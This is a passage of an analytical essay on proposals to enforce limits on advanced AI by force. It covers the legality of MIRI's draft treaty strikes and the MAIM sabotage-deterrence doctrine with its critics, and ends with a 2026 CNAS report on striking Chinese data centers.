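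MIRI's researchers could make a better argument from the view, held by some lawyers, that a threat is imminent when a state has reached its last chance to stop it. If a finished superintelligence could not be stopped, that last chance would come during its training. This could justify a strike on a training run that was plausibly the final step, but not on a run smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1.

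A strike authorized by the Security Council would not need such an argument, because the Council can act against any threat to the peace. But the drafts allow a treaty member to strike even if the Council votes against authorization or a veto blocks it.

Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, argued that a treaty cannot bypass the Charter by giving its own council the power to authorize force. The mechanism Koplow considered was a new body without vetoes that could order military action against violators of a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. The Charter's drafters had foreseen such attempts, Koplow wrote, and under Article 103 a state's Charter obligations override those in any other treaty. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to retaliate when one of them carries out a Protective Action, as Article XII requires, but their promise would not make an unlawful strike lawful.

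The attacker's legal position is least bad when the target is a treaty member that cheated. That state agreed to Article XII when it joined, and a state may consent to foreign force on its territory. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the current government objects. If it doesn't, the attacker is responding to a broken promise about training runs, which is a breach of treaty and not an armed attack. Iran belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) argued that the attacks raised serious questions under the treaty, which balances limits on weapons against access to nuclear energy.

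The AI agreement offers a similar bargain, in which members keep supervised access to AI in return for declaring their large chip clusters. In the November draft, the United States and China receive all of this information unfiltered. The records can clear an honest member of suspicion, but a government that distrusts either power may see them only as a list of targets.

A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving, and it remains open to attack afterward. But it is hard to see how the consent it gave as a member could legally survive its departure, so the attacker would again need Article 51 or Security Council authorization. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and came under UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. The Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, so they are no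 precedent for one state bombing another. They also failed to stop the North Korean program, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also suggest that the two largest powers, the United States and China, could agree to put kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. This might make force between them unnecessary.

A state that never joined has not consented to the treaty's terms, so an attacker would need one of the same two grounds. Yet Article XII treats it like a member that violates the treaty. In one respect it is worse off than such a member, because the procedure for demanding and giving explanations covers only disputes between members. The council may ask a non-member for information, but the non-member has no right to a hearing before it is attacked.

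### Whether procedure restrains force

Like Yudkowsky, Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force for deterrence, but they add that an explicit article can also limit it. Their case assumes that once leaders understand the danger, they will be willing to attack rogue projects with or without a treaty. If so, the procedure can only help, because governments would know what to avoid, an inspection could expose a false alarm, and the promise not to retaliate would make a raid on one building less likely to grow into a war between great powers.

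Barnett and Scher reached a similar view when they compared possible futures. They rated the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high in a world where rivals hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low one applies to a world where countries have already agreed to cooperate, so it is little help in judging the risk of war when a nuclear power refuses.

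The rules are also less predictable than a published limit suggests. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the training threshold immediately, and the change can stand for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A run that was legal when it began could become grounds for an attack a week later. AI develops fast enough that a power like this is probably necessary, but it weakens the claim that everyone would know the limit in advance.

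The bigger weakness is the assumption that governments would strike anyway. Many would hesitate for fear of sanctions or retaliation. Article XII would encourage them to strike by committing members not to impose sanctions or take reprisals over a measured Protective Action, and to agree that it is not aggression. Inspections and the duty to explain might outweigh that encouragement when the target is a fellow member. Outsiders get fewer protections, so the article would more likely lower the threshold for using force against them.

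The reader who called such an agreement incendiary, commenting on the forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, also pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread much less than many experts feared, even though nobody had agreed to "sign a treaty to bomb anyone we think has a reactor". States sometimes attacked nuclear programs, but without a general license to do so. Scher and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history, since India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb outside the NPT and North Korea got it after leaving. The researchers do not think the world would survive one superintelligence, though it has survived these four extra nuclear powers.

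The appeal to self-defense also makes the exception easy for other states to invoke, because every state has that right. If the United States and China declared that self-defense covers the destruction of dangerous data centers, a third country could claim the same right against a rival and ignore the inspections, the public statement and the review. A defender of the draft can fairly reply that any government can already invent such a pretext, and that an agreed standard would make a false one easier to expose. But preventive self-defense is a weak excuse today because most governments reject it, and they would find it harder to keep rejecting it after signing a treaty that endorsed it.

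The drafters could avoid much of this by dropping the appeal to Article 51 and requiring a Security Council resolution for any strike on a non-member. An outsider could not claim that authority. But Russia, Britain or France could then veto action against a project that the United States and China both believed would kill everyone, which MIRI's researchers would surely find unacceptable. They expect the question of striking a non-member to arise rarely, because members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, so most countries outside the agreement could not build a large cluster.

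### Reviewers and officials

In *The end is nigh*, a review of the book for The Spectator, Ball (2025) made the harshest attack on the force provisions. Ball thought they had "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", and mocked the idea that the great powers would trust one another, or that China would not object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. The November draft partly addresses these objections. It assumes that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, lets each check compliance with its own intelligence services, and would have China promise in advance not to retaliate. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, would have made no such promise.

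Transformer's reviewer found the measures understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and objected mainly to the presentation. The reviewer said they had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible", when they could have noted that military force implicitly backs all international agreements. Several of Yudkowsky's allies had made a similar complaint about the Time essay. The claim about treaties is overstated, since nobody expects countries to use military force over a broken fishing agreement, but the worry about presentation had some basis. A commenter on the forum post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, what readers would think the book was about, and its answer included governments prepared to sabotage or bomb rogue data centers.

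The Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) described the proposed treaty's monitoring of chips and its shutdown of research. It did not discuss force, though legal specialists might have been expected to examine the claim of self-defense.

No serving official appears to have commented publicly on Article XII. The closest thing to an official response is an endorsement on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan wrote that the book's proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserve serious consideration, but he did not mention force.

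## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They argued that states need no treaty to carry out such sabotage, and that agreements can follow from the threat later. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, wanted governments to agree on a ban first and to use force only to protect it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

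### Why a rival would attack

The argument is that a government that alone had superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons faster than anyone else. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks gave the examples of missile defenses that could stop a nuclear attack and sensors that could find nuclear submarines. Either might free a government from the fear of nuclear retaliation. If the government lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the government to keep control of the AI or lose it. Officials who think runaway AI is a fantasy can still fear an American or Chinese monopoly.

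The size of the lead matters because neither country can dominate the other if Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect a large lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people and designs its own successors. Hendrycks described a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A head start of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have written about AI speeding up its own development, and argues that a government cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong.

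Rivals also have the means to interfere. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an aggressive bid for dominance will provoke what they call a maiming attack, and that governments that understand this will not make such a bid.

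Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to possible kinetic strikes on data centers. The highest steps are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They described kinetic strikes as probably unnecessary, and on the podcast Hendrycks called them "pretty needless". But the threat of the most severe steps still matters, because without it, a developer who could withstand the milder ones would not be deterred.

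The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, but under MAIM it strikes first, at a project that has not yet harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and call it preemption, comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Most maiming attacks would instead be preventive, like the strikes that Yudkowsky and MIRI proposed.

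Hendrycks and his coauthors think rivals left to themselves could easily blunder into war, so they recommend several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder, so that the victim of a small act of sabotage does not mistake it for the start of an invasion. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attacker could cut a site's power without blacking out a city. Nuclear planners similarly came to prefer military bases to cities as targets. Governments would also learn to tell a destabilizing project from a data center that merely runs consumer services, at first by spying and later through inspections, perhaps with help from AI.

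One unusual recommendation is that governments leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Companies would protect themselves against terrorists and thieves, but a superpower could still get in. Hendrycks argued on the podcast that security that could stop a superpower would take many years and make American companies less competitive, partly because so many of their researchers are Chinese citizens. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War opponents allowed flights over their territory, as a case where states gave up secrecy for stability.

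Hendrycks and colleagues compare deterrence by sabotage with three other strategies: leaving AI alone, agreeing to a voluntary moratorium, and trying to win a monopoly. They reject a moratorium because either side could defect, and they agree with MIRI that a promise nobody can enforce does little good. The monopoly strategy had official support. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks thought such a program would be extremely provocative and impossible to hide, because satellites would see the data center and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

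### Description, prediction or advocacy

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position the AI superpowers are in. Later that month, Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that China was not yet talking in these terms. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of his center, issued a statement titled *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, in which its director said the paper was "a call to action" and not a theoretical exercise.

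These are three different claims. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the MAIM paper was about how the world will work or how it should. A commenter who appears to be one of the MAIM paper's authors replied that it could have been clearer. The commenter thought MAIM describes a fortunate situation in which states can watch and cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so. The commenter also thought governments should work to preserve that situation as technology changes.

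This was a fair description of vulnerability in 2025. But deterrence also requires a rival that intends to attack and a developer that knows it, and there was little sign of either. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that governments saw training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, which does much of its research for the American government, later judged in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking the way MAIM requires. The 2026 attacks in the Gulf and Russia had other motives, so they do not change this assessment.

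Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of being right as a prediction. For simplicity, Delaney assumed that the United States leads and China threatens. The prediction first requires China to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney thought about 70 percent likely. If so, China must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). Given both, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent.

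These are one person's judgments, and the middle step does not fit deterrence well. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would never race and China would never attack, so Delaney's formula would not count the outcome that Hendrycks and his coauthors hope for. Counting it would raise the total. Still, Delaney, a sympathetic analyst who thought the strategic logic of attacking was strong, put the odds well below even, while the paper had presented MAIM as an existing fact.

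People who agree on how likely MAIM is can still disagree about whether governments should want it. Delaney compares three futures. In the first, China's attacks lead to nuclear war; in the second, they lead to a long joint slowdown; and in the third, China does nothing and the United States races ahead. Someone who thinks that researchers cannot make AI safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem anyway, or who strongly opposes China sharing control of the future, will prefer the race. Those who want the pause would build data centers in remote places and leave them exposed, while those who prefer the race would harden them and promise severe retaliation.

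*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader praised much of the post but disliked that it called things inevitable while also arguing for them, which looked to this reader like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is serious because deterrence depends largely on beliefs. If enough officials in two capitals read and believe that rivals will sabotage a dangerous project, that claim becomes more accurate.

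Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation" as security experts grasp the danger. They think governments will then have no trouble justifying sabotage at home or abroad. They add, correctly, that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the norm that grew up alongside MAD was against using nuclear weapons, and it helped make the threats safe to live with. MAIM depends on a norm that permits attacks, including some during peacetime, and the Cold War is a much weaker precedent for that.

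### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what a threat of sabotage has to achieve. Suppose that a state gains 100 if it races to superintelligence and succeeds, loses 40 if a rival sabotages the project, and gains 20 if it holds back. If the state thinks that the chance of successful sabotage is *p*, racing is worth on average

100(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 100 − 140*p*.

This is less than 20 only when *p* is more than 80/140, or about 57 percent, so a 50 percent chance of losing the whole project would not stop a state with these preferences.

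Here *p* is the chance that the rival attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack works. If the rival is certain to attack and succeeds 80 percent of the time, racing is worth −12 and the state holds back. But if the state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is bluffing, *p* drops to 56 percent, racing is worth 21.6, and the threat narrowly fails to deter it.

Hiding or hardening the project has the same effect. Suppose that the state moves some of its chips underground and spreads the rest over many sites, so that even a determined attack works only half the time. Racing is now worth 30, and it would still be better than restraint if the protection used up less than 10 of that. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave their projects exposed, but any state inclined to race gains by ignoring the advice. The commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford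 and Delaney's article suggested that a rival could threaten to attack a large underground data center while it was still under construction. That might work, but excavation would then be grounds for an attack, long before anyone had trained a dangerous model at the site.

Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the project, if it goes ahead, will cause it a loss of 200. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 60. Sabotage would remove that danger, but the rival thinks it carries a 20 percent chance of a war that would cause a loss of 400. That is an expected loss of 80, so the rival holds back. Then its strategists read that great powers regard the sabotage of AI projects as a limited and understandable act, which the victim would probably not answer with war. They lower their estimate of the risk of war to 10 percent. The expected loss from sabotage falls to 40, and the rival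 attacks. Sabotage has the lower expected loss whenever the estimated risk of war is below 15 percent.

The two calculations are linked if the developer can follow this reasoning. While the rival puts the risk of war at 20 percent, it will not attack, so the developer can race without fear of sabotage. Once the rival's estimate drops to 10 percent, it will attack, and the developer, expecting this, will hold back if sabotage is likely enough to work. A threat therefore deters only if others believe that the threshold for force is low enough, and the simplest way to convince them is to lower the threshold.

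A theory of deterrence by sabotage cannot be published to only one side, and it may not persuade both sides equally. If it persuades only the developer, the rival stays as cautious as before and the developer holds back for fear of an attack that would never have come, which is the best result for peace. If it persuades only the rival, the developer races and the rival attacks. The rival's earlier caution about the risk of war may also have been correct, in which case accepting the theory was a mistake.

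### Where the line is

Under MAD, both sides knew what would bring retaliation, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney see no such clear trigger in AI development. A country could build slightly larger data centers and train slightly better models every few months, and its rival would never have a clear moment to object. Mazarr, with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already made a similar criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*.

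Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI by itself. They think sabotage is clearly justified at that point. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has tested it. Courts likewise enforce inexact standards, such as laws that require people to behave "reasonably". A state that sees its rival getting too close can also start with a small act of sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line.

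Delaney's later review accepted much of this, adding that Russia is wary of flying into NATO airspace even though nobody has announced exactly what would get a plane shot down. But a blackout or a stray jet is a public event, while a recursion would take place on a company's own servers, and companies hand research over to AI gradually. A laboratory where AI does nine tenths of the research has not crossed the line Hendrycks and Khoja drew, and a foreign government could hardly tell when people stopped doing the last tenth. Vagueness also makes it easier to use AI as a pretext for an attack.

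David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, argued that the line may also come too late for a rival to act, because a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier lines if necessary. Their second answer depends on rivals accepting inspections before the crisis starts.

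### What a rival can see

A state also has to know what is going on inside its rival's laboratories. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold described two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage it needlessly. Or American spies might miss a better way of designing models until it was too late. Something like this had happened on a small scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers because its developers had relied more on clever methods than on large numbers of chips, which satellites and customs records can reveal.

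Arnold's greater worry was a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and decides to attack first. More spying might not help, because spies who measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot be sure which they came for. A country that fears sabotage will also try to look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that bad intelligence makes war more likely, but they blamed the race to superintelligence and said the problem would exist without MAIM. They think that frightened states will consider sabotage with or without a published theory, and that their proposed inspections and talks would at least reduce the guesswork. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that states would be calm without MAIM, but a weaker one to the charge that the doctrine itself adds to the danger. Two governments can misjudge each other's AI without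 either one attacking, but a doctrine of acting on those judgments makes each mistake more dangerous. Arnold thought that MAIM could still work if governments tracked better indicators and set clear thresholds. His article is one of the better criticisms of the Center for AI Safety's proposal, and it appeared in a magazine that the center funds and Hendrycks edits.

### When projects scatter or dig in

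Data centers are easy targets now, but that may not last. Wildeford and Delaney noted that a company can rebuild a damaged site or move its training elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that sabotage can slow AI but probably not stop it, because much of the progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any particular cluster. As training becomes cheaper and easier to spread across many sites, developers will at some point be able to surpass today's most capable models without large data centers.

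Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about the period before that point. Leading projects will improve their security, and they can use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software. If spies and hackers can no longer get in, missiles will be the only remaining means of sabotage. A government might then wrongly believe that its opponent is training a very advanced system in a certain building, and its only choices would be to bomb the building or do nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that the milder methods were much use even in 2025, since cyberattacks seldom disable anything for more than a few weeks and there were already dozens of large sites.

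Hendrycks and Khoja never mention *Against racing to AGI*, but they answer part of its objection when responding to other critics. They argue that hardening would take a great deal of time and money, so a threat that only drives a rival to harden its project still slows it down. They want MAIM to last only for some years, until governments can replace it with a system of verification. If a rival hardens its project and refuses every request for talks or inspections, they write, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

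The phrase is delicate, but it is hard to think of a next step against a hardened project other than using heavier weapons or giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore confirms the philosophers' fear more than it answers it. The effect on data center owners could also be the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja want. After Iran's attacks, the United Arab Emirates began to split up its planned AI campus and did not offer inspections.

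### Whether anyone would dare

Some critics think MAIM is dangerous, others think its threats are empty, and the three RAND strategists think both. As Mazarr summarizes their criticism, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Neither side would know when the critical moment had arrived, so they would watch each other with near paranoia, in what the strategists called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

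The figure of hundreds of targets is for an attack meant to destroy a whole industry. Interrupting a single recursion would take much less, if the attacker knew where it was running. But unless the developer then gave up, the attacker would have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States, in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, said it might answer a severe cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might well fear nuclear war more than American domination, which is uncertain and some way off. They would then be like the rival in the example with a 20 percent risk of war, and the Americans could ignore them.

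Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics keep judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a saboteur does not need weapons that would survive a first strike, and can stay anonymous because a developer will fear sabotage even without knowing who might carry it out. They expect states to begin with small acts and gradually show that they are prepared to go further. This makes the threat of small attacks believable, but if those attacks are secret, the victim cannot ask the attacker what it wants and may blame the wrong country.

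Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned whether even a believable threat would deter. A state that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, because either way the program is gone. In the worked example, restraint would then be worth −40 instead of 20, and racing would be the better choice unless sabotage were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states should tie their threats to especially risky methods such as a recursion, so that a developer can keep most of its AI program by avoiding them. That is probably the best defense of the scheme, but it works only if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary research and trust each other to do so honestly.

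The RAND strategists called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and argue that stopping one is self-defense and that making one could count as an act of war. The moral argument has some merit. The legal argument faces the same obstacle as MIRI's drafts, since training an AI is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also have no treaty or council to judge whether a project is a bid for dominance, so the state that feels threatened decides.

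Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. They borrow a phrase from the history of the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Hendrycks and Khoja think this problem is manageable because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, military hackers prepare attacks on it, and analysts in both countries can follow the argument about superintelligence as well as anyone. Even if the analysts do follow it, the decision to race would belong to a president or a party leader, perhaps one whose advisers had promised an easy victory.

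Even so, the two philosophers do not reject deterrence. They think that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether the race or deterrence would raise it more. A few years of enforced delay would give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. But governments in a state of mutual deterrence might build AIs that seek power over their rivals, and those could be harder to control. The two philosophers prefer cooperation, backed by inspections and sanctions.

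### Riding out the transition instead

In April 2026, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes ways to make sabotage less tempting. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who had helped write the earlier criticism of MAIM, advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to prepare to counter whatever weapons its adversaries develop with AI, so that it avoids disaster however the technology turns out. They advise against trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They took the idea from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

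Mazarr's essay has a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, watch the other closely, and hide, disperse and defend its data centers. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, so preserving it now means making a first strike pointless.

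In the example, resilience changes the rival's calculation even though its view of force stays the same. If better defenses cut the rival's possible loss from 200 to 100, its expected loss from doing nothing falls to 30. That is less than the expected loss of 40 from a 10 percent risk of a war with a loss of 400, so the risk is no longer worth taking. A mutual promise not to attack could also start to build a norm that protects data centers in peacetime, which MAIM would make very difficult.

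A government cannot follow both plans, because MAIM requires exposed data centers and RAND's researchers want protected ones. The choice depends mainly on how one expects superintelligence to arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with new abilities often taking years to yield any practical advantage. If so, no rival will suddenly become dominant, and resilience should be enough. If AI systems that develop better AI can give one state a decisive lead within months, a state that has spent its money on resilience may have prepared for the wrong threat. And if the main danger is that people lose control of the AI, defending data centers may only make it harder for outsiders to stop a reckless developer.

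### Washington's response

MAIM quickly became a normal subject of discussion among American security analysts. RAND's strategists wrote detailed criticisms, and Lawfare invited Hendrycks onto its podcast within weeks. *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggested that MAIM could deter countries as MAD had, or encourage them to cooperate on AI. Most critics thanked Hendrycks and his coauthors for starting the discussion. Mazarr called the idea "compelling" but argued that it would not work.

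Official American policy has gone in another direction. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. A government that took MAIM seriously would hardly announce a bid for dominance that is supposed to provoke sabotage, unless it thought its rivals were bluffing. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

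Some of what MAIM recommends may be going on in secret. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers, such plans probably existed before March 2025. Finding one would then be weak evidence of the paper's influence. It would be stronger evidence if an official warned a rival against an "intelligence recursion", or ordered new data centers to be built away from cities so that a rival could sabotage them without endangering residents.

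### Why it fared better than Yudkowsky's essay

Hendrycks and his coauthors included kinetic strikes on data centers in a policy paper two years after Yudkowsky was mocked for a sentence about an airstrike. Readers of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* noticed the contrast and argued about the reasons for it.

One reader who knew the policy world in Washington could not see why people who worked on AI risk had been so nervous about the subject, since security officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with bombs. Among those officials, it would be embarrassing to call AI a major national threat and then rule out military force. Another reader explained that people had mocked Yudkowsky, and that others in the field had concluded they should never mention force. Some had told this reader that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes was among the worst things anyone had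 ever done for AI policy.

A third reader thought the two proposals fairly similar in the abstract, but said that Yudkowsky had not explained how governments would get from the present to his treaty or what they would try before an airstrike. Hendrycks and his coauthors set out an escalation ladder with bombing near the top and several milder measures below it. Officials also need to believe less to accept MAIM than to accept Yudkowsky's case, which depends on the near certainty that superintelligence will kill everyone. MAIM requires only the suspicion that a rival with superintelligence would use it, and suspecting rivals is part of a security official's job.

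The difference in wording probably mattered too. Yudkowsky told governments to "be willing to destroy" a data center, which made the recommendation his own. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leaders "may contemplate" kinetic attacks, which describes what others might do. Hendrycks and his colleagues were also better connected than Yudkowsky. One commenter observed that Schmidt had been influential on AI in the Biden years and that Hendrycks, through xAI, must be close to President Trump's advisers. By 2025, worry about AI had become common enough that the people who voiced it no longer had to answer for one another's views.

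MAIM was received more politely than Yudkowsky's proposal, and its methods are more restrained, since it begins with spying and treats bombing as a remote possibility. But it sets fewer limits on who may act and when. Yudkowsky wanted force only to protect an agreed ban, while MAIM lets any capable state act on its own judgment against any other, including the United States, without an agreement. The difference in reception also affects the norm against such attacks. Officials who laugh at a proposal are not preparing to carry it out, and their laughter shows others that the old norm still stands. When they discuss a proposal respectfully, even to disagree, the exception it contains becomes easier to raise again.

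## The 2026 report on striking Chinese data centers and China's response

Delaney tested the logic of MAIM by asking whether China would sabotage an American lead in AI. On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by its analyst Jacob Stokes. The report considers the opposite case, in which China is about to reach AGI first and the United States has to decide whether to stop it. Its summary does not mention military strikes. Two weeks later, American and German news sites were saying that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centers, and Chinese outlets had already denounced the idea.

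### A study that takes AGI for granted

Stokes assumes a world where AGI is imminent or already exists and speculates about what the two governments would do, without predicting that AGI will arrive. This AGI is less extreme than the superintelligence that worried Hendrycks and his coauthors, and Stokes also expects less of it. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. AGI could speed up economic growth, give one state more control over the world's information, or produce new weapons. It could also escape its makers' control or have unplanned political effects. Stokes discusses the limits of all five to bring some realism to a debate that "often veers into the fantastical".

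The report describes four phases. First both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both do. Stokes warns that these phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. A strike to keep China from getting AGI belongs to the second phase, but a government that cannot tell the second phase from the first might bomb a project that was years from success. If it mistook the third phase for the second, it would be attacking a country that could already use AGI to fight back.

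The report makes nine recommendations. The fifth is to have officials work through a simulated crisis to find out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The sixth is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others are much less confrontational, such as opening diplomatic channels with China and putting AGI on the agenda, or tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models. On September 2, CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* presented the report as a study of how AGI would affect U.S.-China competition, alongside pieces on chip exports and Chinese open-source models.

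Analysts disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI. Stokes concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, argued that Chinese policymakers have other goals. He wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, by contrast, argues that the Communist Party now regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and cites state-funded computing centers and research programs. If Chan is right, an American strike would probably hit a site that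 was not working on AGI, but if the Jamestown Foundation is right, the site might be working on both AGI and ordinary AI, because in its account Beijing is pursuing AGI while also spreading ordinary AI through the economy.

### What Stokes wrote about strikes

According to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, Stokes called on the American government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures could feasibly keep China from reaching AGI first. Stokes wrote in the body of the report that if China made a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, Washington should consider extreme actions, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. Some of these strikes could be preventive, carried out before China had AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh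 the risk of a general war.

Other journalists quoted blunter passages about how easy and how dangerous bombing would be. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, published on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quoted Stokes as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that bombing them would cross "a major threshold" that neither country had crossed before. Cyberattacks, by contrast, might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French programming site Developpez.com put Stokes's warning first. Its article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes in translation the report's description of bombing as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

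Stokes wanted the government to study strikes and did not recommend carrying one out. An exercise could persuade officials that a strike would fail or start a war, and they might then drop the idea for good. But it could also give them a list of targets, a sense of what evidence they would need, and the habit of treating a strike as a practical question. Exercises are part of military planning, so a government that held this one would have moved further toward using force than any government did in response to Yudkowsky's essay.

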